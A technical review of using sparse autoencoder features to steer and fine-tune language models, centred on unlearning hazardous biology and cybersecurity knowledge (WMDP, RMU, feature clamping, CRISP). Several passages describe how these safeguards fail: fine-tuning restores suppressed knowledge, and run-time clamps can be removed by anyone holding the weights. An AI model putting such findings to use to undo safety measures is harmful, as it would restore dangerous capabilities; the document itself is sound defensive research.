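# Sparse autoencoder features as training penalties and fine-tuning targets

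## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it can enter training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. People can name many of these features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes one for sycophantic praise, which Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and one for the idea that humans have flaws, which OpenAI found in GPT-4. Researchers built SAEs to inspect language models, but since 2023 some have also tried to use the features in training, for instance by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever a feature tied to unwanted knowledge is active.

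### The residual stream and the dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, where it stays until another layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. All later computation starts from the residual streams at a given depth, so they are a natural place to inspect and change what the model computes.

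The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the vector space and only a few are present at a time. An SAE therefore searches for directions, usually more of them than the vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

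Write $h$ for the model's vector at one token and one layer. The SAE computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying row $i$ by $h$ and adding a bias gives the pre-activation $z_i$, a signed number. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ turns it into the activation $a_i$, which is zero for nearly every feature on any given token. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, the direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a bias. (Some papers lay the matrices out the other way, so that their rows are these columns.)

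Three choices of $\sigma$ turn up again and again:

- ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token and zeroes the others.
- JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and zeroes it otherwise.

To fit the SAE, researchers hold the language model fixed and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(a).$$

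The first term is the reconstruction error. $S(a)$ measures how far the activations are from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 norm for $S$, which is the sum of the activations. Penalizing this sum shrinks the activations that should be large as well as those that should be zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which brought JumpReLU to SAEs, instead counts the active features (the L0 norm). TopK needs no sparsity term because $k$ fixes the count.

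The L1 norm also depends on how each feature is scaled, which matters for anyone who later penalizes activations. If you halve a feature's encoder row and bias and double its decoder direction, a ReLU SAE produces the same reconstruction with half the activation. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every $d_i$ to length one. Without a convention like this, activations of different features aren't on a common scale, and a penalty that adds them up weights the features arbitrarily.

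No SAE reconstructs $h$ perfectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they fed its reconstructions back into the model, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Methods that work through features can't target anything in the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

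### A worked example

In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions, and the dictionary has three features and a decoder bias of zero. At some token, $h = (2, 1)$.

| Feature | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Decoder direction | Pre-activation | ReLU activation | JumpReLU activation ($\theta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.4) | −0.3 | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
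| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1's pre-activation is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.0, and the others are computed the same way. With ReLU, the reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.3 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 1.2), and the squared error is 0.05. JumpReLU drops feature 2, as TopK with $k = 1$ would. This makes the description sparser, but the reconstruction becomes (1.6, 1.2) and the squared error rises to 0.20.

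Suppose we want to turn off feature 1 on this token. A penalty on its activation pushes $h$ in the direction opposite the feature's encoder row, since $a_1$ falls fastest that way. Moving $h$ in that direction until the pre-activation reaches zero gives (0.4, 0.2). (In real training, the penalty changes $h$ only through the model's weights, so the path is less direct.) Subtracting the feature's contribution to the reconstruction, 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6), instead gives (0.4, −0.2). Both methods turn off feature 1, but they pass different vectors to the next layer, with opposite signs in the second coordinate. Both also turn off feature 2, which neither targeted, because its encoder row overlaps with the directions in which $h$ moved.

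A feature has two vectors. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature activates, and the decoder vector writes into the stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair, whereas earlier work mostly identified it with its decoder direction alone. The distinction also affects how far we can trust a feature's name, because people often name features from the texts that activate them, which is evidence about the encoder. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, and a feature with a clear name can have little influence on the text the model generates.

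In the JumpReLU column, feature 2 has a pre-activation of 0.3 and an activation of zero, so a penalty on its activation is zero and has zero gradient. The model could have any pre-activation up to the threshold of 0.5 without penalty. A penalty on the pre-activation would keep pushing it down, even below the threshold and into negative numbers. Whether that is excessive depends on what the weak signal means, which we can't determine from the activation alone.

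### Changing a run and changing the weights

The simplest way to use a feature involves no training. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the usual procedure: while the model is running, compute the activations, clamp one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$, and let the rest of the network continue from the edited vector. Adding $(\alpha - a_i)\,d_i$ to $h$ makes the same edit without introducing the reconstruction error. Neither method changes the model's weights. The edit is made by extra code that runs at every token, so anyone who has the weights can run the original model by leaving that code out.

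Training changes the model's weights. A loss function scores the model's output, and the gradient of the loss measures how much a small change to each weight would change that score. The training algorithm then adjusts all the trainable weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Once training ends, the SAE is no longer needed, because the changed behaviour is stored in the weights. But the same weights process every text, so a change meant for one topic can also affect others.

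The SAE was fitted to an earlier version of the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that their raw activations stayed very similar, while the features computed by an SAE from the original model diverged significantly. This is a concern for any objective that relies on those features throughout training.

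Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text) needn't touch every weight individually. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction beside it:

$$y = W_0 x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with a rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ without adding computation when the model runs, and anyone who has kept $BA$ can subtract it again. LoRA still counts as a change to the weights, because after the merge there is no separate piece of code to switch off. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for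 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses LoRA to adapt a language model to a frozen SAE.

### Four entry points

Features can enter training in four ways, and the cleanest way to tell them apart is to follow the gradient.

The most direct is a penalty in the loss. The experimenter picks a set $F$ of features and trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_{i \in F} a_i(h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This looks like the sparsity term of the SAE's own training, but the roles have swapped: the dictionary is now frozen and the language model moves. The penalty's gradient passes back through the encoder into $h$, and from there into the layers that produced $h$. Layers after the SAE's position get no gradient from this term, and the decoder never enters the calculation. The sum also covers only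 the features on the list. If a larger dictionary has divided the concept among several narrower features (feature splitting), or a specific feature has taken over some of a general one's cases (feature absorption), the penalty misses part of its target.

Features can also be removed in the forward pass, which changes the model's computation but not the loss function. During training, the experimenter subtracts the chosen features' contribution from the residual stream, or projects their decoder directions out of it, and the model has to do the task with what is left. Because the task gradient runs through this altered computation, later layers adapt to working without the removed direction. Under a full projection, earlier layers get no gradient for writing along that direction at that point in the network. The experimenter then removes the ablation, hoping the model has learned a solution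 that doesn't need the feature. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* reports that this produced the intended generalisation in 13 of 17 cases.

The penalty above is lowest when a feature is zero. Another option is to penalize how far features move from their activations in a reference model. The experimenter keeps a frozen copy of the model, runs the same text through both, and adds a term such as $\beta \lVert a(h) - a(h_{\text{ref}}) \rVert_2^2$ to the loss. Gradients update only the model being trained. If a feature's activation is 2.0 in the reference model, the penalty is zero at 2.0 and equal at 1.0 and 3.0. This is useful for changing one behaviour while preserving the others, though it protects only what the dictionary can represent.

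Features can also be used only to prepare training data. One can steer a model with a feature to write a certain kind of training example, or use feature activations to select examples from an existing pool. Training then uses an ordinary loss on ordinary text, and no gradient passes through the SAE. A flaw in the dictionary can still lead to bad examples, but people can read the examples before training, a check that the other three routes don't allow.

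### Early attempts

The first experiments instead trained the features' own settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF*, a 2023 MIT project that followed *Towards Monosemanticity* within months, inserted an SAE into Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and froze everything except two new vectors. One vector rescaled each feature's pre-activation and the other shifted it. With 2,048 features, that left 4,096 trainable numbers, each tied to a feature that a person could in principle look up. The team had planned to apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but existing software couldn't handle the modified architecture, so they fine-tuned on arithmetic questions.

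Fine-tuning didn't improve the model's arithmetic. Inserting the SAE unexpectedly lowered the loss from 6.449 to 6.270, and fine-tuning then left it unchanged. The changes to individual features were more suggestive. The feature that training scaled up most was active on colons, which appear twice in every line of the arithmetic data, and the one it suppressed most was active on newlines. The SAE came from a version of Pythia fine-tuned on chess games, where a newline precedes the word "Score", while in the arithmetic data it precedes "Answer". The team guessed that this mismatch explained the suppression but didn't test it. A plausible explanation for two outlying features is weak evidence for the method when the loss didn't change, and the mismatched SAE makes it hard to tell whether the method or the set-up was at fault.

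The same project measured how much an inserted SAE degrades the larger Pythia 6.9B. Replacing one component's output with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss from 3.193 to 3.201, while deleting the output raised it to 3.227, so the reconstruction lost roughly a quarter of what the component contributed to prediction. Such errors compound from layer to layer, and the team judged that inserting SAEs at more than one layer would badly degrade performance.

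A later project called ISaeRFT (Interpretable Sparse Autoencoder Representation Fine-Tuning) simplified the scheme to one learned scaling factor per feature and made it work with standard training software. In early runs with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the loss on preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) fell significantly in as few as 20 steps. This was a better result than the MIT project's, but the runs included no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning and no test of the model's behavior afterwards. Many of the scaling factors never changed. A factor receives a gradient only on tokens where its feature is active, and most features are active on very few tokens.

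## Unlearning by clamping features while the model runs

Penalizing features during training grew out of a simpler method that leaves a model's weights unchanged. That method was meant for unlearning, which is making a model stop showing chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. In 2024, researchers found the SAE features for an unwanted topic and clamped them while the model ran, but fine-tuning worked better. In 2025, two groups reported better results after changing when the clamp applies, so it is unclear how much the clamped features themselves contribute.

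### The benchmark and the method to beat

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of unlearning with several thousand multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by academics and consultants. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. To avoid publishing a guide to building weapons, the writers asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, related topics and components of it. The biology part has 1,273 questions and the cybersecurity part 1,987. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to release. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

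The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the fine-tuning method that later SAE work had to beat. RMU needs a target set of text whose knowledge should go (for biology, research papers from PubMed) and a retain set on which the model should stay as it was (Wikipedia articles). Write $h_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ for the same vector in a frozen copy. For a target text of $T$ tokens and a retain text of $T'$ tokens, RMU minimises

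$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{target}} \lVert h_t - c\,u \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\beta}{T'}\sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The experimenter draws a random unit vector $u$ before training and keeps it fixed. The number $c$ is large, typically in the hundreds for the Gemma models in this section. The first term pulls the residual stream on hazardous text towards one long, meaningless vector that later layers can't use. The second term keeps the stream close to its original values on harmless text. Li and colleagues computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it.

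On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that researchers use to check for side effects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which is hard to see in the MMLU average.

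Low scores don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous text. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of its knowledge, though not all of it. So RMU seems largely to train the weights to detect hazardous text and then disrupt the residual stream. Clamping an SAE feature can also work by detecting hazardous text and then disrupting the model.

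### Clamping one feature, then many

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted an unlearning method that people could inspect. They used the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 features.

They counted a WMDP question only if the unmodified model chose the right answer under all 24 orderings of the four options, which random guessing would almost never achieve. For Gemma 2B, that left 172 of the 1,273 biology questions. The filter was still imperfect, because on 39 of the 172 the model chose correctly every time even with the question deleted from the prompt. The options alone can hint at the answer. In WMDP, "All of the above" is usually right, and the longest option is right 42% of the time.

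To choose features, Farrell and colleagues dropped any that were active on more than a certain share of Wikipedia tokens (1%, for example), then took the few remaining features that were most often active on the biology target set. While the model ran, they set a chosen feature to a fixed value on every token where it was active, and left it at zero elsewhere.

Their case study used a single feature in Gemma 2B that activates on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP texts. One WMDP question is about why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The unmodified model assigned a probability above 0.99 to the right answer, A. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and setting it to −5 made very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of A began to fall, and by about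 −20 the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to C, a wrong answer. The model's score on unrelated MMLU subjects hadn't dropped even at −30.

Zeroing a feature may fail where clamping it to −20 works because zeroing removes only what the feature accounted for, and the same information may survive in other features or in the reconstruction error. Clamping to −20 pushes the residual stream along the feature's decoder direction to a point it never reaches on ordinary text. In the earlier toy example, zeroing feature 1 turned $h = (2, 1)$ into (0.4, −0.2). Clamping it to −20 gives (−15.6, −12.2), which is almost nine times as long as the original vector and points in nearly the opposite direction. The change is less extreme in a real residual stream, which has many more active features, but it's still hard to call this removal. The bat question fits this reading, since the model switched to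 a confident wrong answer instead of guessing.

A single feature covers only a narrow range of questions, so Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B, at values from −1 to −100. They compared the results with RMU at a range of settings. Both methods could lower WMDP accuracy by about the same amount. For the same amount of unlearning, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it did less harm to next-token prediction on ordinary web text. Clamping 10 features harmed prediction less than clamping 20 or 50. They concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to change a lot before the approach could succeed.

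### Clamping only when the input looks hazardous

This clamp changed a feature only on tokens where the feature was active. But a harmless text can activate a biology feature for a token or two, and each time it does, the clamp injects a large vector. The 2025 replies set a stricter condition for clamping.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used the base version of Gemma 2 2B and an SAE at layer 7. They selected features in much the same way, but used harmless biology instead of Wikipedia as the retain set, so the chosen features had to separate dangerous biology from safe biology. They tested two clamps. Clamp Prime raises the activation threshold that triggers clamping slightly above zero and clamps the chosen features (in the best run, five features at −300). Refusal Clamp uses the biology features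 only to detect dangerous biology. If any of ten features exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, whose automatic label relates to refusal, to −500.

| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that a model keeps by the share of above-chance WMDP accuracy that it loses. Refusal Clamp scores slightly higher than the other methods because it brings WMDP closest to chance, but it also has the largest loss on MMLU, where RMU lost nothing. These are the best runs of each method, and a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to show that one method is better. The comparison is also slightly biased towards clamping because, as Khoriaty and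 colleagues acknowledge, their RMU models had only Wikipedia as a retain set, so training may have treated all biology as dangerous.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, moved the decision from the single token to the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, has four steps:

1. Compute each feature's mean squared activation on the target set and on the retain set. Keep the features in the top 5% by the ratio of the two, and from these take the 20 with the highest target score. Call this set $F$.
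2. For an input $x$ of $T$ tokens, compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active:
$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,a_i(h_t) > 0 \text{ for some } i \in F\,\big].$$
3. Set a threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on the retain set, so that only about 5% of harmless texts exceed it.
4. If $\rho(x) > \tau$, set all 20 features to −500 on every token. Otherwise change nothing.

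A 40-token question with a biology feature active on 24 tokens has $\rho = 0.6$, while a history question that mentions a plague once might have $\rho = 0.03$ and not trigger clamping.

Muhamed and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with the same 24-orderings filter. That left 522 biology and 275 cybersecurity questions, on which the unmodified model scores 100% by construction. For each method, they took the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. On biology, the guardrail brought accuracy down to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' clamp. On cybersecurity, accuracy fell to 26.7%, 88.0% and 52.7%, in the same order. RMU had done better in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it brought cybersecurity scores close to chance on three larger models. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that their cybersecurity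 target set was too small for gradient-based methods. The guardrail makes the model 3.6% to 7.3% slower to run.

### How much the detector contributes

Muhamed and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. When they kept the older token-level clamp and changed only how they chose the features, WMDP biology accuracy fell by a further 8% on average at equal clamp strength, with similar MMLU scores. The input detector mainly reduced side effects. Strong clamps already removed the target knowledge without it, but they also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the detector, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%.

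This probably explains much of the gap between 59.2% and 29.6%. The token-level clamp was limited to five features at −200 to stay within the 1% allowance on MMLU, while the guardrail could use 20 features at −500.

At that strength, the choice of features may not matter, because almost any push so large might ruin an answer. Each decoder direction has length one, so 20 directions at right angles, each clamped at −500, add up to a push about 2,200 units long. The best RMU run on the same model and layer pulled the stream towards a vector of length 400. But Muhamed and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy was already close to its lowest at a clamp of −25, so the method doesn't depend on enormous values. They didn't test their detector with random directions in place of the biology features, or with a canned refusal in place of the clamp. Either test would have helped show what the biology features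 add beyond detection.

Farrell and colleagues had run a similar control on their own clamp. They kept the chosen features as triggers but clamped randomly picked ones. On Gemma 2 2B, unlearning became much weaker and the damage to prediction grew, so the particular decoder directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well.

Refusal Clamp is a similar case. It uses its biology features only for detection, yet it reached the lowest WMDP score in its comparison. The refusal label doesn't explain the low score, because if the label is right, setting the feature to −500 should make the model less likely to refuse. The clamp more likely lowered the score by disrupting the model. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with adversarial suffixes (strings optimised to force out an answer), it produced gibberish, as did their RMU model.

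WMDP was an easy test for the detector. In Muhamed and colleagues' biology experiment, the MMLU questions came from history, geography, computer science and human aging. For cybersecurity, they replaced computer science with biology. The biology experiment therefore didn't test whether the detector could distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary textbook biology, where Li and colleagues had found that RMU did damage. In another variant, Muhamed and colleagues chose the features without any target data by searching an online catalogue of feature labels for "Biology". The search returned features for cell processes, genetics and laboratory methods, and clamping those still beat RMU. A general biology detector seems to be enough to do well on this comparison.

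They ran a harder test on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark whose target and retain sets are closely related. In one part, the target set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. After fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on the novels, they applied the guardrail, and the model's knowledge score fell from 33.9 to 1.8 on the target set while rising from 35.3 to 37.1 on the retain set. Verbatim recall of the novels fell by only 45%. A detector built on SAE features can evidently make fairly fine distinctions, at least when the target is a specific body of text.

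Most of the gain in 2025 therefore seems to come from the detector, with a smaller and less consistent contribution from the directions that the clamp writes. The SAE supplies that detector, but Muhamed and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary text classifier, which might do the same job.

### Leaving the clamp out

Clamping changes a model's output but not the knowledge stored in its weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that suppressing one French feature in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed its French output but left its comprehension of French intact. Farrell and colleagues noted that the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights after their intervention, but saw a use for clamping when people can reach a model only through an API run by the developer. Researchers are still developing methods for that setting, including *Test-Time Unlearning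 via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

A run-time clamp can have an advantage against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Muhamed and colleagues simulated such an attack by fine-tuning on the WMDP biology questions for ten epochs (passes through the data). The RMU model quickly regained its accuracy and ended up more accurate than a base model given the same fine-tuning. With the guardrail on at test time, the RMU model stayed near 25%, while the base model's score rose slowly. When they also kept the guardrail on during the base model's fine-tuning, its accuracy stayed near chance until about the seventh epoch.

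Clamping works as a safeguard only if the attacker can't change the code around the model. Khoriaty and colleagues say the clamp is trivial to remove once someone has the weights, so a developer who wants to release the weights must change the weights themselves. Farrell and colleagues had suggested this as a next step, and in 2025 a method called CRISP did it by using SAE features in the fine-tuning loss.

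## Unlearning by penalising feature activations in the loss

*CRISP* (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections; Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to fine-tune a model instead of clamping the features while the model runs. It finds features that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then trains the model to lower their activations on the hazardous text. CRISP beat RMU on most measures in its own paper, but in a later test, fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge it had suppressed.

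### Choosing the features

CRISP runs a target set and a retain set through the model and records each feature's activations. For feature $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of tokens on which it is active and $A_i$ the sum of its activations. The two selection scores are

$$\Delta_i = n_i^{\text{target}} - n_i^{\text{retain}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{A_i^{\text{target}}}{A_i^{\text{retain}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CRISP takes the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_i$ in each layer and drops any whose ratio $r_i$ is below 3. Here is how the scores work for two invented features:

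| | Viral infection | Laboratory measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Active target tokens | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| Active retain tokens | 100 | 6,000 |
| Mean activation when active (target, retain) | 5, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Count difference $\Delta_i$ | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Ratio $r_i$ | 6,000 / 400 = 15 | 18,000 / 12,000 = 1.5 |

The measurement feature has the larger count difference, but the ratio test removes it because it is common in all biology papers. The infection feature easily passes the ratio test and is kept if its count difference of 1,100 is among the top $k$. The order of the steps matters for rare features. A feature active on 40 target tokens and no retain tokens has a very large ratio, but its count difference is only 40, so it is probably dropped before the ratio test.

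Because $\Delta_i$ compares raw counts rather than rates, the target and retain sets need to be about the same size. For biology, Ashuach and colleagues sampled 5,000 documents on expert-level virology for the target set and 5,000 on general biology for the retain set, and cut every document to 1,000 characters.

### The three losses

The first loss lowers activations on the target set. For one layer with $N$ features, of which the set $F$ passed selection, it is

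$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{target}} \Big[\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} a_i(h_t) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j(h_t)\Big].$$

The first part is the feature penalty from the opening section, averaged over the chosen features. The second part is the mean activation of *all* the features, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ between 10 and 50, so the loss also penalises features that nobody selected.

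This second part can be large. The best biology run on Gemma 2 2B used $k = 30$ and $\lambda = 30$. Suppose the SAE has 16,000 features, and on some token 80 of them are active with a mean activation of 5. The second part is then 30 × 400 / 16,000 = 0.75. If three of the 30 chosen features are active at 10 each, the first part is 30 / 30 = 1. Each chosen feature has about 19 times the weight of any other feature, but many more of the others are active. Ashuach and colleagues say CRISP modifies only a subset of relevant directions, which doesn't quite fit the loss they give.

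The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, is RMU's retain term, which keeps the residual stream on the retain set close to the original model's. It doesn't involve the SAE. The third loss, for coherence, applies the same formula at the model's final layer to 20 short, harmless explanations of topics in the target field, such as how vaccines work. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these texts. The total is

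$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + 0.99\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}.$$

CRISP averages the first two losses over several layers. For biology, these were every second layer from 4 to 14 in Gemma and from 4 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Training changes only LoRA corrections in layers 3 to 9. The gradient from a penalty at layer 28 therefore passes back through 19 fixed layers, and training can lower the activation there only by changing what layers 3 to 9 compute.

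### Results on WMDP

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, a method by Gandikota and colleagues. ELM trains LoRA corrections so that the model's output probabilities on the target concept resemble those for a harmless alternative, and it has its own fluency loss. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 hyperparameter settings for each method. The retain accuracy below is accuracy on the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU.

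| Model | Method | WMDP biology | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) | Concept (0–2) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untouched | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 56.60 |
| | ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 33.93 |
| | RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 52.51 |
| | CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 60.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Untouched | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 1.78 | 54.37 |
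| | ELM | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 22.13 |
| | RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 51.91 |
| | CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 1.63 | 56.70 |

On Llama, CRISP lowered WMDP accuracy further than RMU and lost under three points on ordinary biology, compared with nine for RMU. On Gemma, RMU unlearned slightly more than CRISP but again did more damage to ordinary biology. Across the 200 settings for biology, CRISP kept more ordinary biology knowledge than RMU or ELM at comparable levels of unlearning.

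Cybersecurity was a weaker test because the models' accuracy was lower to begin with. Before unlearning, Llama scored 40.95% and Gemma 33.90%, where guessing would score 25%. CRISP lowered these scores to 29.38% and 27.26%, and RMU lowered them to 33.70% and 28.67%. The two methods had similar retain accuracy, with CRISP scoring 53% on Llama and 38% on Gemma, and RMU scoring 55% and 36%. Every retain score is a whole percentage, which suggests the test has about 100 questions, so a two-point gap is probably two questions.

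### What the overall score rewards

The overall score is the harmonic mean of five numbers: 100 minus WMDP accuracy, retain accuracy, MMLU, and the fluency and concept scores, each multiplied by 50. A harmonic mean is the count divided by the sum of the reciprocals, so the smallest number has the most influence. For every fine-tuned model in the table, the smallest number is the scaled fluency score.

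Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 100 sentence openings per field, such as one about how antiviral drugs work, and each model continued them for up to 50 tokens. Claude then rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency, and again for how clearly the concept was present. Claude was told to ignore relevance and informativeness when rating fluency, so a fluent but false continuation can still get full marks. The ratings do detect when a model's text breaks down. After the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", RMU's model produced strings of repeated small words and ELM's said it wouldn't discuss the subject, while CRISP's wrote ordinary sentences about viral proteins.

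By our calculation, fluency accounts for more than half of CRISP's lead over RMU in the overall score. If RMU on Llama had CRISP's fluency score and kept its own other four scores, its overall score for biology would rise from 52.5 to 58.5, against CRISP's 60.1. That is about 6 of the 7.6 points between them. On Gemma, fluency accounts for about 2.6 of the 4.8 points. CRISP has an advantage in fluency because it trains on Claude's explanations of the same kind of topic, while RMU has no fluency loss. Ashuach and colleagues also left fluency out when they chose the best setting for each method, so a gentler RMU setting might have scored better overall.

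The overall score also counts hazardous knowledge a model never had as unlearned. Untouched Gemma gets 66.1 out of 100 for "unlearning" cybersecurity because it started at 33.9%. CRISP raises that component to 72.7, but fluency falls from 52.5 to 40.5 on the same scale, and the untouched model has the higher overall score, 52.57 to 49.02. In all four combinations of model and field, the untouched model outscores both RMU and ELM. The overall score is somewhat useful for ranking methods that unlearn about equally well, but not for judging whether a method was worth applying.

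In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about Harry Potter. CRISP lowered accuracy further than RMU on both models. On Llama, accuracy fell to 29.52% with CRISP and 34.19% with RMU. But this time the Llama model trained with RMU was more fluent (0.82 against 0.64) and scored higher overall (58.02 against 53.81). On Gemma, the CRISP model was more fluent and scored higher overall.

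### Whether the SAE explains the gain

CRISP differs from RMU in several ways. It lowers feature activations, whereas RMU pulls the residual stream towards a random vector. It also matches the original model at 6 to 13 layers instead of one, trains LoRA corrections instead of full weight matrices, and adds the coherence loss. Ashuach and colleagues ran no ablation that separates these changes, so their results don't show that the SAE is responsible for any difference in performance.

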